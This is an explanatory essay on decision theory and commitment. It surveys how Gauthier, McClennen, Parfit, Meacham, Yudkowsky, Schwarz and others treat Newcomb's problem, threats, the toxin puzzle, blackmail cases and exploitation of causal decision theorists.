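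Threats usually fail the test. Suppose Gauthier and his neighbor have been maintaining a lane together, and the neighbor stops helping because he expects Gauthier to do the work alone. Gauthier threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves him with no lane, which is worse than maintaining it himself, as he would have done without the threat. So he shouldn't carry it out, and because he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat, even if it would probably have worked. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence on the ground that if a threat is rational to make, it is rational to carry out, but he withdraws that defense here.

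Gauthier finds that the same test can undermine a useful assurance. Suppose returning his neighbor's help has an 80% chance of leaving him with a payoff of 8 and a 20% chance of leaving him with 0. His expected payoff from giving the assurance is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than the 5 he gets without cooperation, so giving it seems worthwhile. But he will learn whether he is unlucky before he has to return the help, and if he is, the test will rule out returning it. The neighbor gets 10 if Gauthier returns the help and 0 if he doesn't, so the neighbor's expected payoff from helping is only 0.8 × 10 = 8. The neighbor can get 9 by working alone, so he refuses to help.

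Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to general policies. If a firm loses money by retaliating against one competitor's price cut but is still better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliating, it should retaliate. A policy could not justify carrying out a threat that wiped out everything the policy had gained. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them looks best from every point in time.

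### Three ways of handling a later choice

Edward McClennen also defends keeping to plans, but starts from what agents lose by not keeping to them. The economist Robert Strotz had distinguished myopic from sophisticated choosers, and McClennen added resolute ones. Suppose a binding device is on sale at 6AM for $100,000, and three agents would all prefer to take both boxes at 8AM if they considered only the effects of that choice.

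- The myopic agent plans to take one box because that plan looks best, and doesn't ask whether it will carry the plan out. It takes both boxes, as the predictor probably foresaw. Its expected payoff is $101,000.
- The sophisticated agent foresees that it would abandon the plan, so it buys the device. Its expected payoff is $900,000 less the fee, or $800,000.
- The resolute agent adopts the plan and carries it out because it has adopted it. It needs no device, and its expected payoff is $900,000.

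The same differences appear in McClennen's game between Row and Column. A myopic Column gets 2, and a sophisticated one that gives up 0.2 to make a visible commitment gets 2.8. A resolute Column gets 3 if Row knows about the resolution. As Yudkowsky notes, a resolution that Row doesn't believe could leave Column with the worst result. If Row refuses and Column still reciprocates, Column gets only 1. This problem doesn't arise with Newcomb's predictor, who foresees private resolutions as well as public ones.

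In the chapter *Connections* of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) describes resolute choice as a solution to "a very specific problem". It is meant for agents whose way of evaluating options conflicts with standard expected utility theory, such as the player with the Allais preferences. A causal agent maximizes a form of expected utility, so it needs a further reason to be resolute. The obvious candidate is the $100,000 that resoluteness saves. But a causalist can agree at 6AM that being resolute would be good and still ask at 8AM why an agent that has already saved the fee should give up another $1,000.

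### Rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and irrational to act on it. In his main example, an armed robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him insane for a short time. The robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. While insane, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

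Taking the drug was rational, so the bridge principle implies that burning the manuscripts is rational too. Gauthier had replied that the crazy acts do some good, because they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber watched the man take the drug and already knows what it does. In this version, the acts have only bad effects, but the disposition that produces them is still worth having. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that such acts are rational.

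One could answer that the drugged man isn't keeping a commitment. He never planned to burn the manuscripts and isn't deliberating in any recognizable way, whereas the hitchhiker remembers a promise and decides whether to keep it. A principle limited to plans that the agent made and can still think about would not apply to the robbery.

Parfit's other example is harder to dismiss. Two people live on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim manages to become someone who ignores threats, which saves his life on one occasion. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the victim would lose almost nothing by handing it over. Should he ignore this threat as well?

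If the test is whether the man with the coconut is better off than if he had never acquired the disposition, he should act on it even though he will die, because without it he would have died some time ago. Parfit thinks it absurd to die now because a disposition was useful in the past. Gauthier's treatment of policies makes the same kind of comparison, so it faces the same objection. Requiring that the disposition still be useful at the time of the act avoids this result. But that requirement also lets the hitchhiker break his promise, because by 8AM he has already benefited from being trustworthy and would be better off losing that disposition for long enough to keep the $1,000.

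Parfit also distinguishes what a policy requires from its side effects. The hitchhiker needed to be trustworthy at 6AM, and paying at 8AM is a consequence of having been trustworthy. On this view, such acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects" of a useful disposition. A causalist can describe Newcomb's problem in the same way, since the disposition to take one box helped get the opaque box filled, while the act of taking one box leaves $1,000 behind. Showing that people do better if they believe the bridge principle would not support it, because a reward for believing the principle would not make it true.

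### Present reasons and settled plans

Brian Hedden has defended a more general view, time-slice rationality, that rules out the bridge principle. On this view, what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your present mental states. Your earlier self's plans, like another person's, may be good evidence about what to do and may have changed the options you face, but they have no authority over you. An agent at 8AM should take its 6AM resolution into account when estimating whether box B is full, and then choose as it would if it had arrived at the same beliefs and aims in some other way.

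Time-slice theorists can still disagree about which act to choose. An evidentialist among them can take one box at 8AM, because doing so is good news given the agent's present beliefs, while a causalist takes both. Neither will pay the stranger or drink the toxin merely because of an earlier plan.

Michael Bratman gives plans more weight than this, but less than Gauthier does. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate their activities, so they can reasonably leave most plans alone unless something important has changed. A driver who chose a route at home needn't choose again at every junction. Plans also help with temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who wants to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence. Her preference changes because the indulgence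 is close, and it will change back.

Bratman proposes asking how the agent would feel about the choice once the plan was over. The saver would be glad if she had stuck to her plan and sorry if she had abandoned it, which is a reason to stick to it now. The person who drank the toxin would regret drinking it, since the money was already in the bank. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka that a rational agent who foresees this regret can't form the intention to drink. Keeping a resolution to take one box seems to fail the test too, at least for a causal agent, who can foresee regretting the $1,000 it left behind.

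### Burgess's two stages

In *The Newcomb problem*, Simon Burgess divides the problem into two stages, separated by the moment when the predictor has gathered the information it will use. Burgess argues that you should commit yourself to one-boxing during the first stage, while you can still influence whether the predictor puts the million in the box, but that two-boxing is the rational option afterwards. In an example from the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's paradox*, the prediction depends partly on a brain scan, so the first stage lasts at least until the scan is complete.

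For the second stage, Burgess distinguishes two kinds of expected outcome. The $900,000 figure for one-boxing uses evidence you would have only if you took one box, and that evidence is hypothetical while you are still deliberating. Burgess thinks you should calculate from the evidence you actually have, and that two-boxing has the better expected outcome whatever that evidence is.

Whether Burgess can also advise the committed agent not to reconsider at 8AM depends on when he gives the advice. Suppose the agent isn't sure that it will keep its resolution. At 6AM, each percentage point it adds to its chance of taking one box raises its expected payoff by $7,990, so "Become someone who won't reconsider" is excellent advice. At 8AM, by Burgess's own way of calculating, each extra point lowers that payoff by $10. If the agent asks him then whether to reconsider, he can't say no on the ground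 that reconsidering would make it worse off.

He could reply that a genuine commitment leaves nothing to reconsider, just as the bound agent that Schwarz describes makes no decision at 8AM, so there is no irrational decision to defend. But this reply treats the commitment as a binding device. Not everyone has one, and someone who merely makes a firm resolution may still be able to reconsider it.

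Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes these two kinds of binding. An agent may have an extra option that leads directly to the outcome of a plan, or it may have the willpower to follow the plan through a series of choices. Willpower doesn't help an agent that always does what standard decision theory recommends, because it won't perform an act the theory forbids, even if the act is part of its plan. So a perfectly rational agent, as Burgess understands rationality, needs the extra option. An agent with only willpower must be ready to act irrationally at 8AM, and Burgess would have to accept something like Parfit's rational irrationality. This position is consistent, but an adviser who holds it has to stop recommending the resolution as soon as the predictor has its information.

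### A decision as a golf swing

Burgess's division assumes that the resolution and the choice are separate acts that one can assess separately. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, deny this. They compare a decision with a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, even though the ball has already left the club and the follow-through can't affect it. But the parts of a swing depend on each other, so someone who isn't going to follow through won't strike the ball properly.

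They then imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons like a two-boxer. She thinks that once the club has passed the ball, the shot is already either good or bad, and stopping the swing will protect her shoulder either way. She plays one bad shot after another because she mistakenly treats the end of the swing as independent of the beginning.

In the same way, Viger and colleagues argue, a decision in Newcomb's problem begins by the time the predictor examines the player and ends when she takes the boxes. Her rationality holds the decision together, because a rational person's beliefs, aims and choices fit together over time. Her psychological make-up causes both the prediction and the choice. Wolfgang Spohn, whose causal argument for one-boxing extends to the toxin puzzle, had already treated the decision as a common cause of this kind, but he placed it at the time of the interview.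 Viger and colleagues think it artificial to say that someone has decided before she has thought about the matter, so they treat the interview as an early part of a decision that is still going on.

The comparison supports the two-boxer in one respect. The injured golfer's shot is ruined because she is going to stop before she has hit the ball. If someone grabbed her arm just after contact, the ball would fly just as well. A causalist will say that the player at 8AM is like a golfer whose ball is already in the air, who should protect her shoulder if she still can. Viger and colleagues answer that the player can't treat her choice as an interruption from outside, because whatever she does will come from a process that left signs for the predictor to read. They agree that an outsider should take both boxes. If the player falls ill and a friend whom the predictor never examined takes her place,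 the friend's choice is independent of what is in the box.

Viger and colleagues' appeal to coherence is less convincing. They say that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last moment would be acting against her own psychological history, and so irrationally. But by that standard a lifelong causalist should take both boxes, because doing so fits her history. To show that she should take one box, they have to add that a rational player does whatever reliably gets the most money, which causalists dispute.

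### Acting as you would have bound yourself to act

Causalists sometimes blame their theory's bad results on the agent's inability to bind itself. Meacham examines this excuse with a case that involves no prediction. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Eating them all would be worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses Eden, and that loss is worth −10. No single piece affects whether the total is infinite, so under standard decision theory she should accept each one, and she ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would keep Eden and get nearly all of the apple.

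Meacham doesn't think it defends the theory to point out that Eve would do well if she could bind herself. She can't, and other decision rules would do better in her actual situation. He constructs one, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever made a commitment or had the chance to.

The rule evaluates complete strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy *S* is the sum, over all possible worlds *w*, of

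*initial probability of w given S* × *value of w*.

The initial probabilities are those the agent had before it got any of its evidence or, in some versions, those an ideal agent would have started with. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that strategy assigns to its present problem. The strategy can take account of everything the agent has learned, but the agent doesn't use what it has learned to choose between strategies.

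"Given *S*" can be read evidentially or causally. In the standard timeline, one-boxing is the better strategy on both readings when viewed from a time before the prediction. The readings recommend different choices if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. Nothing the agent could ever have done would then affect the box's contents, so the causal version recommends taking both boxes. Meacham's causal rule is like Reena's dated algorithm, with the cut-off moved back to the beginning of the agent's life.

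The rule looks back to probabilities the agent no longer has, but Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's present values and its present estimate of what its initial probabilities were. This version's recommendations depend only on the agent's current state and options. A time-slice theorist, who thinks that reasons must come from the present, therefore needs a further argument against giving the old probabilities this role.

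Meacham acknowledges that the rule has some unattractive results. In its evidential version, it requires you to leave the $1,000 behind even when you can see what is in both boxes. The rule also requires an alcoholic to go to a bar and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she is there, because going and not drinking would be the best strategy if she followed it.

The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* discusses a harder case, known as Bomb. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in the left box because it expected you not to take that box. If you take the left box, you slowly burn to death. If you don't, you only have to do some cleaning. You are the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. It would have been rational to bind yourself beforehand to take the left box, since the predictor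 would almost certainly have foreseen this and not put a bomb there. The post applies the case to functional decision theory, a relative of Yudkowsky's theory that recommends taking the left box even now. Meacham's rule seems to do the same, if the cleaning matters at all and death isn't trillions of trillions of times worse than cleaning. Gauthier's test doesn't, since keeping the commitment would now leave you much worse off than if you had never made it.

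### An agent that never had the chance to commit

Suppose an agent first hears of Newcomb's problem at 8AM, an hour after the prediction. Burgess would tell it to take both boxes, because it can no longer influence the predictor. Gauthier's theory implies the same choice. The agent has no earlier intention to honor, so it should choose the act with the best consequences from then on, unless it had earlier adopted a general policy that covers such cases. On Bratman's view, the agent has no plan that it could reasonably follow without reconsidering, so it has to deliberate afresh.

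Parfit and Hedden would give this agent the same advice they would give an agent that had resolved at 6AM to take one box, because neither thinks the resolution is itself a reason. A causalist agent takes both boxes, and an evidentialist agent takes one.

Resolute choice in its basic form gives no guidance to an agent without a plan. McClennen considers an extension in which the agent asks what it would have resolved to do if it had thought about the matter earlier. This comes close to Meacham's rule, which recommends taking one box unless the rule is causal and the prediction was made before the agent existed. Viger and colleagues also recommend one box, but they would deny that the agent starts deciding only after the prediction. On their view, its decision was already under way when the predictor examined it, even though the agent had not yet heard of the boxes.

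## Valuing correct reasoning and valuing good results

Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham all recommend keeping to a plan partly because agents who do so end up better off. That argument can persuade only an agent that wants its way of deciding to produce good results. An agent might care more about reasoning correctly and accept ending up poorer as a result.

### Two causal agents

Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent of each kind. One is proud of its "treasured rationality" and would not depart from it for any amount of money. It knows that its choice does not control what is in box B, and it will not act as if it did. If someone offers at 6AM to turn it into a one-boxer, it refuses without regret. The other agent cares only about money. It also takes both boxes if it first hears of the problem at 8AM, but at 6AM it would gladly rewrite itself to take only box B, because it has no attachment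 to its way of reasoning.

The proud agent is reflectively consistent, since it doesn't wish for a different decision algorithm, but Yudkowsky calls this consistency trivial. A causal agent could raise its expected winnings by $799,000 by rewriting itself at 6AM, but it will decline if it values its present algorithm at more than that. Any algorithm, however bad, can be reflectively consistent in this way. An agent that always picks the first option in alphabetical order will want to stay as it is if it values alphabetizing highly enough. The proud agent's problem also differs slightly from the one philosophers discuss, which stipulates that the agent cares only about the money.

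Few causalists resemble the proud agent. Gibbard and Harper say that two-boxers want to be millionaires as much as one-boxers do, and Schwarz thinks that you should commit at 6AM to taking one box if you can. Yudkowsky himself, in his 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, distinguishes causalists who believe that two-boxers are doing their best to win from people who think that two-boxing is reasonable but predictably loses. The proud agent is closer to the second group. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce belong to the first, and they dispute what counts as doing one's best when the money is already in place.

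Marion Ledwig complained that people keep arguing for taking one box without offering a formal theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky answered that he would like to have such a theory, but thinks it wiser to value winning than to value having the theory, just as a scientist should value truth above being scientific.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Two-boxers know this before they choose, and they want the money just as much as one-boxers do. One-boxers therefore ask them, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" According to Schwarz, this is the only argument for one-boxing that Arif Ahmed discusses at any length in his book on the subject.

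Gibbard and Harper reply that if someone predicts behavior well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), adds that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". There was no million in the box when they chose. He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the choice doesn't cause the reward. (If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, one two-boxer in ten does find a million, and takes it along with the thousand.)

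Lewis at first hoped that one-boxers could accept this moral too. He thought a predictor could reward in advance whatever their theory calls irrational, so that they would be the ones who ended up poor. He then shows that this is impossible, using the case of a reliable predictor that announces it will fill box B if and only if it expects you to make the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational.

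- If taking one box is the irrational choice, the predictor fills the box for people it expects to take one box. Taking one box is then excellent news, so the theory calls it rational.
- If taking both boxes is the irrational choice, taking both becomes the excellent news, and the theory calls that rational.
- If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational and the box is empty in either case. Taking both then gets you an extra $1,000, so they aren't tied.

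Each case contradicts itself, because an evidential agent that expects one choice to bring the million will for that reason call the choice rational. It therefore can't expect, when choosing, that only the irrational will be rich, whereas a causal agent can. Lewis concludes that the argument ends in a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently deny that their poverty proves anything and one-boxers can consistently disagree. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales also defends the view that the argument doesn't settle the dispute.

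### What Rachel concedes

James Joyce tells the story as a conversation, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. A psychologist who predicts people well stops you on a Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Irene refuses and is rich, while Rachel accepts and has $1,000.

Rachel explains that she and the psychologist both knew she was the type who takes the money. She therefore had good reason to think that her account was empty and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses it. Rachel admits that she does, and that she would have been better off. Irene thinks this settles the matter, but Joyce says that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

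Suppose that a bank clerk had switched the two accounts by mistake over the weekend. Rachel would have ended up with $1,001,000, and Irene, still refusing the $1,000, would have ended up with nothing. So Rachel can envy Irene's position and still think that Irene wasted $1,000.

Yudkowsky asks what Irene's "type" consists of. Rachel would be content to belong to any type whose members refuse the money. She doesn't want Irene's genes or her way of thinking. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he advises, "Just do the act you envy," and makes it part of his definition of rationality that you never envy someone else's mere choices.

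Rachel can answer that she envies the disposition to refuse, not the act. If she had been someone on Friday who would refuse on Monday, the psychologist would have made the deposit. By Monday, refusing would only lose her $1,000. Yudkowsky would reply that if she does refuse, then she was such a person on Friday, whether or not she knew it. Rachel's wish to have been that person concedes only what causalists already concede about planning at 6AM, so the dispute over what she should do on Monday remains.

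### The Alphabetical Box

Yudkowsky agrees with Gibbard and Harper that some problems reward bad reasoning. In his example, a superintelligence offers you a choice between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill your daughter unless you choose by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet.

In this thought experiment, a superintelligence reads your thoughts and will kill your daughter if you pick box A because of the consequences, so you can't save her by working out that box A is the better choice. A human parent might be helpless, but a program that can edit its own code could add a clause telling it to choose alphabetically between two labeled boxes during one particular hour, without calculating the consequences. By its present standards, the program should add the clause, and Yudkowsky says he would think less of any algorithm that didn't.

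Yet nobody concludes that alphabetizing is rational. An agent can therefore do worse than others, know in advance that it will, and want a different algorithm, all without reasoning badly.

An agent can also do worse without even wanting a different algorithm. Yudkowsky supposes that a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum, while the gum itself gives some protection:

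| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing is the sensible choice for a carrier, even though a carrier who chews is far more likely to die than a non-carrier who doesn't. The carrier has reason to wish for different genes, but not for a different way of deciding.

### Which problems are fair

To decide whether Newcomb's problem is like these cases, Yudkowsky needs a test for when doing badly counts against an agent. He proposes that a problem is fair if it is decision-determined, meaning that nothing about the agent affects its results except its decision-type. The Alphabetical Box fails because the superintelligence looks at how you decide. The gum case fails because the gene affects your chances whatever you choose. Newcomb's problem passes because the only thing about you that its rules use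 is your choice, first at 7AM, when the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and again at 8AM, when you take one box or both.

Past results alone do not show that a problem passes Yudkowsky's test. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was sick for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was sick for a month. The choice of vaccine may not be the only cause of the difference. Perhaps everyone who took vaccine B had a certain gene, and vaccine B would make people without the gene sick for only a day. If you know you lack the gene, you would be foolish to copy the majority and take vaccine A. Yudkowsky therefore applies his test to the mechanism that produces the results.

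Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, rely on a similar test. They defend a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier theory. The new theory tells an agent to ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, including the output's effects wherever a predictor has modeled that procedure. Causalists can compare it to "alphabetical decision theory", which also does well when a predictor rewards its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's problem "punishes two-boxers" rather than rational agents, because the predictor doesn't care how anyone decides. An agent who chooses alphabetically and takes only box B will probably find the million too.

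A causalist may prefer a stricter test, on which a problem is fair only if it is action-determined. Yudkowsky admits that there is "a scent of justice" in holding agents responsible only for what they have already done. Causal agents do as well as anyone on action-determined problems, but Newcomb's problem isn't one of them. One can also object that decision-making exists to bring about good effects, so a predictor who reacts to a decision before it is made is as irrelevant to rationality as someone who pays people to believe that the sky is green.

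Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and some passengers will pay $100 afterwards while others won't. A selfish driver who can tell them apart picks up only the ones who will pay, and does so for the money, not to reward a way of thinking. People who deal with each other try to predict each other, so Yudkowsky thinks a theory of choice should handle this kind of influence even when it is slight.

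Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that any neutral test of fairness will favor functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the theory does at least as well as its rivals whenever the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behavior in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that if "depends" means evidential dependence, evidential decision theory will often do better. If it means what a causalist would mean, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He grants that there is a reading on which functional decision theory does better than its rivals in many problems, but thinks that this reading is tailored to the theory.

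Some restriction is still necessary. The forum post *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong* describes a government that tortures everyone who accepts functional decision theory. A reader replies that one can invent such a world for any theory. Yudkowsky's test excludes these worlds without naming a favored theory, which is a point in its favor. But the test also presupposes that an agent at 8AM should answer for the decision-type that the predictor examined at 7AM, and a causalist can deny this while accepting the exclusion.

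### The million in plain view

People who judge choices by results face a harder case when both boxes are transparent. The predictor again puts the million in box B if it expects you to take only that box, but now you can see whether it did. At 8AM you see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other, so you know for certain that taking both gets you $1,001,000 and taking only box B gets you $1,000,000.

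An evidential agent takes both, because its choice can't be news about a box it has already seen into. If the predictor is still right 90% of the time, the averages are:

| | Opaque box B | Transparent box B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal agent | Both boxes, $101,000 | Both boxes, $101,000 |
| Evidential agent | One box, $900,000 | Both boxes, $101,000 |
| Agent that always leaves the thousand | One box, $900,000 | One box, $900,000 |

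The evidential agent can no longer ask the causal agent why it isn't rich. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that someone with a third theory could ask them both. The evidential agent would even pay up to $799,000 to avoid being shown the inside of an opaque box B before choosing, because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking, which would be very bad news about the contents.

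The agent in the last row is richest on average, but it gives up $1,000 every time, even though doing so can no longer gain it anything. In one case out of ten it sees that box B is empty, leaves the thousand anyway, and gets nothing. Suppose the predictor instead filled box B if it expected the agent to leave the thousand on seeing the million there. The agent could then take the thousand whenever box B was empty, and would average $900,100, but it would still have to leave the thousand when it saw the million.

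In *Why one-box?*, a forum discussion, one participant doubted that a human being could take only one box if the visible boxes held something really precious. Another replied that such a person would probably never see the second box "as anything but empty". That is a reason to be someone who leaves the thousand, but it isn't a reason for someone who can already see the million to leave it, unless that person judges the act by how people with the same decision-type do overall.

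Schwarz thinks the advice to leave the thousand is insane. He says the same about functional decision theory's advice in a blackmail case where paying $1 would save you from ruin. The theory tells you to refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough at avoiding people who refuse. Schwarz considers that reliability irrelevant once you are being blackmailed, because you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill makes the related objection that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another.

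Whether payers or refusers do better in the blackmail case depends on which people one compares. Among people facing a blackmailer, payers do better, because they lose $1 while refusers are ruined. Refusers can do better in the population as a whole, because they are seldom blackmailed. Suppose ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay. Refusers then lose less on average only if she mistakenly approaches fewer than one in 100,000 of them. Schwarz accepts that the wider comparison matters to an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime. To judge theories of choice, he prefers to compare their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He acknowledges that he can't prove his test is better.

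The reader dxu, who doubted that a causal agent could repair itself, replies to Schwarz that the victim in the story might be the real you or a hypothetical version whose behavior the blackmailer considered while deciding whether to act. Your answer determines which, since the blackmail probably never happens if you refuse. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He understands the point about how the situation arose but sees no argument that it affects what he should do now.

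Schwarz also suggests that an engineer could get the good results by giving a causal agent suitable aims. Someone proud enough to prefer exposing a blackmailer to paying her will refuse on ordinary causal grounds, and blackmailers will learn to leave such people alone. Likewise, two people who care about each other's prison sentences will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise in a world like ours.

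### A causal agent that volunteers to lose

Lewis could say that two-boxers never had a million to lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, look for a case in which this excuse fails because the agent could have kept its money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. You may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. You have no coin or other random device that she can't predict. Whichever box you buy has a 25% chance of holding the $3, so buyers lose 25 cents on average:

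0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An evidential agent keeps its dollar. A causal agent reasons that yesterday's prediction is over and that at least one of the boxes must be full, since the seller leaves out the money only where she expects a purchase. The probabilities that the two boxes are full therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. Buying that box looks worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

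The causal agent buys a box and then agrees with the seller that it is probably empty. The case resembles Death in Damascus, except that the man in Damascus has to go to one of two cities, while the buyer can decline both boxes. Deliberating longer doesn't help, because when the agent is equally inclined toward each box, both still look worth 50 cents.

The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values one of them at least 5 cents above its price, and the seller makes about 5 cents per sale on average.

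In the version spread over two days, the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer you the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if you pay her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict your answer to this offer, and you can't commit on Monday to what you will do on Tuesday.

| What you do | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Pay on Monday | Certain loss of $0.20 |
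| Refuse on Monday, buy a box on Tuesday | Average loss of $0.25 |
| Refuse on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday | No loss |

A causal agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so. So it pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept all its money by refusing twice. An evidential agent that expected to turn into a causal agent overnight would also pay.

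In Newcomb's problem, causalists explain the agent's change of answer by the prediction made in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this explanation, and note that an evidential agent needs a similar one when the boxes are transparent, since it would commit to one box before seeing the contents but not afterwards. Nothing comparable happens between the Monday and Tuesday choices, because the seller made her prediction before both. Schwarz's general defense, that an agent should treat its later acts like another person's, still applies, but it means the agent pays 20 cents on Monday to protect itself from its own reasoning on Tuesday.

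### How causalists can respond

A causalist may deny that anyone could predict a causal agent well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that most people are somewhat predictable, even when being predictable puts them at a disadvantage. They report that an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the agent were a computer program, a seller who knew its code could predict its choices perfectly.

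A buyer would do better by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, since a randomly chosen box is full half the time. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box that looks better. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes if she saw one. Tossing would then cause a loss, so the causal agent would go back to choosing without a coin. Requiring a ratifiable act doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent sure of buying one box should prefer the other, and an agent sure of buying neither should think that both are probably full.

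Other causalists could change the theory so that an agent uses several sets of probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected result under any of them. Each box is a bad purchase under at least one set, so the agent buys neither, but it can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This seems to avoid the difficulty, though it gives up the usual rule that a rational agent has a single probability for each possibility.

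An agent might instead follow the plan it would have chosen before its first decision. That removes the sure loss, because refusing twice is a better plan than paying on Monday. It doesn't help when there is only one decision, and it can make the recommended choice depend on trivial details. Suppose a predictor scans you on Friday and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If you had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, your first decision came before the scan, so under this rule you should take one box. If you had no peppermint to decide about, your first decision comes after the scan, and you should take both.

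J. Dmitri Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a dialogue in which a two-boxer named Chloe comes to hold that the sign of rationality is creating wealth over the long run, rather than having it. This measure favors two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because any million was in place before the choice and the two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever is there. It is harder to reconcile with buying from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, because buyers end up 25 cents poorer on average than if they had walked away. The argument leads Chloe to a new causalist theory.

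In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow discusses another sequence of choices in which causal agents can be exploited and end up poor in the long run. He urges caution before treating this as a refutation. He thinks causalists first need a better account of when a choice among a few options counts as part of a larger choice.

### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers are running different experiments. To find out what a drug does, a pharmacist varies the drug and holds everything else constant. A decision theorist can do the same in thought, but has to decide what to vary.

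If you vary the act and hold the contents of box B constant, everyone gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. You can't hold the contents constant if you vary the agent's decision theory, because the theory affects the prediction, and agents whose theory recommends one box usually get the million. The result is the same when the boxes are transparent. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its justification is that agents who use it do well, and points out that a causalist can accept the second comparison, since it too measures only causal effects.

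The economist Thomas Schelling defended a similar attitude in game theory. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. If they follow a theory that derives its advice from axioms, they pick at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

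Greene sets three conditions for a proper test of an ideal theory. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited power to calculate, and the rewards must not depend on which theory they use. Killing everyone who follows causal decision theory would not test the theory, just as poisoning the patients who receive a flu drug would not test the drug. Newcomb's problem meets the third condition because the predictor responds to predicted one-boxing. Greene adds that causalists should stop saying the predictor rewards irrationality as such, and accept that on their view rational agents end up worse off.

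A success-first theory can permit a choice that would be bad news. If a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, changing your decision theory has no effect on whether you have the lesion, so the theory permits smoking if you enjoy it.

Greene finds none of the existing success-first theories entirely satisfactory. Under Meacham's causal rule, for example, an agent uses only its initial probabilities. If the predictor made its forecast at noon on July 1, 2017, the agent would have to estimate from these whether it was living before or after that moment, and it is hard to see what probability the agent could give to either.

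A two-boxer can accept the results of both experiments. The imaginary two-boxer in *Why one-box?* agrees that the one-boxing agent wins, but credits a decision only with the winnings it causes. To judge the choice at 8AM, Greene has to add the premise that an act is rational if the most successful theory recommends it. This premise is close to the bridge principle, with theories in place of commitments, so Parfit's objection applies to it too.

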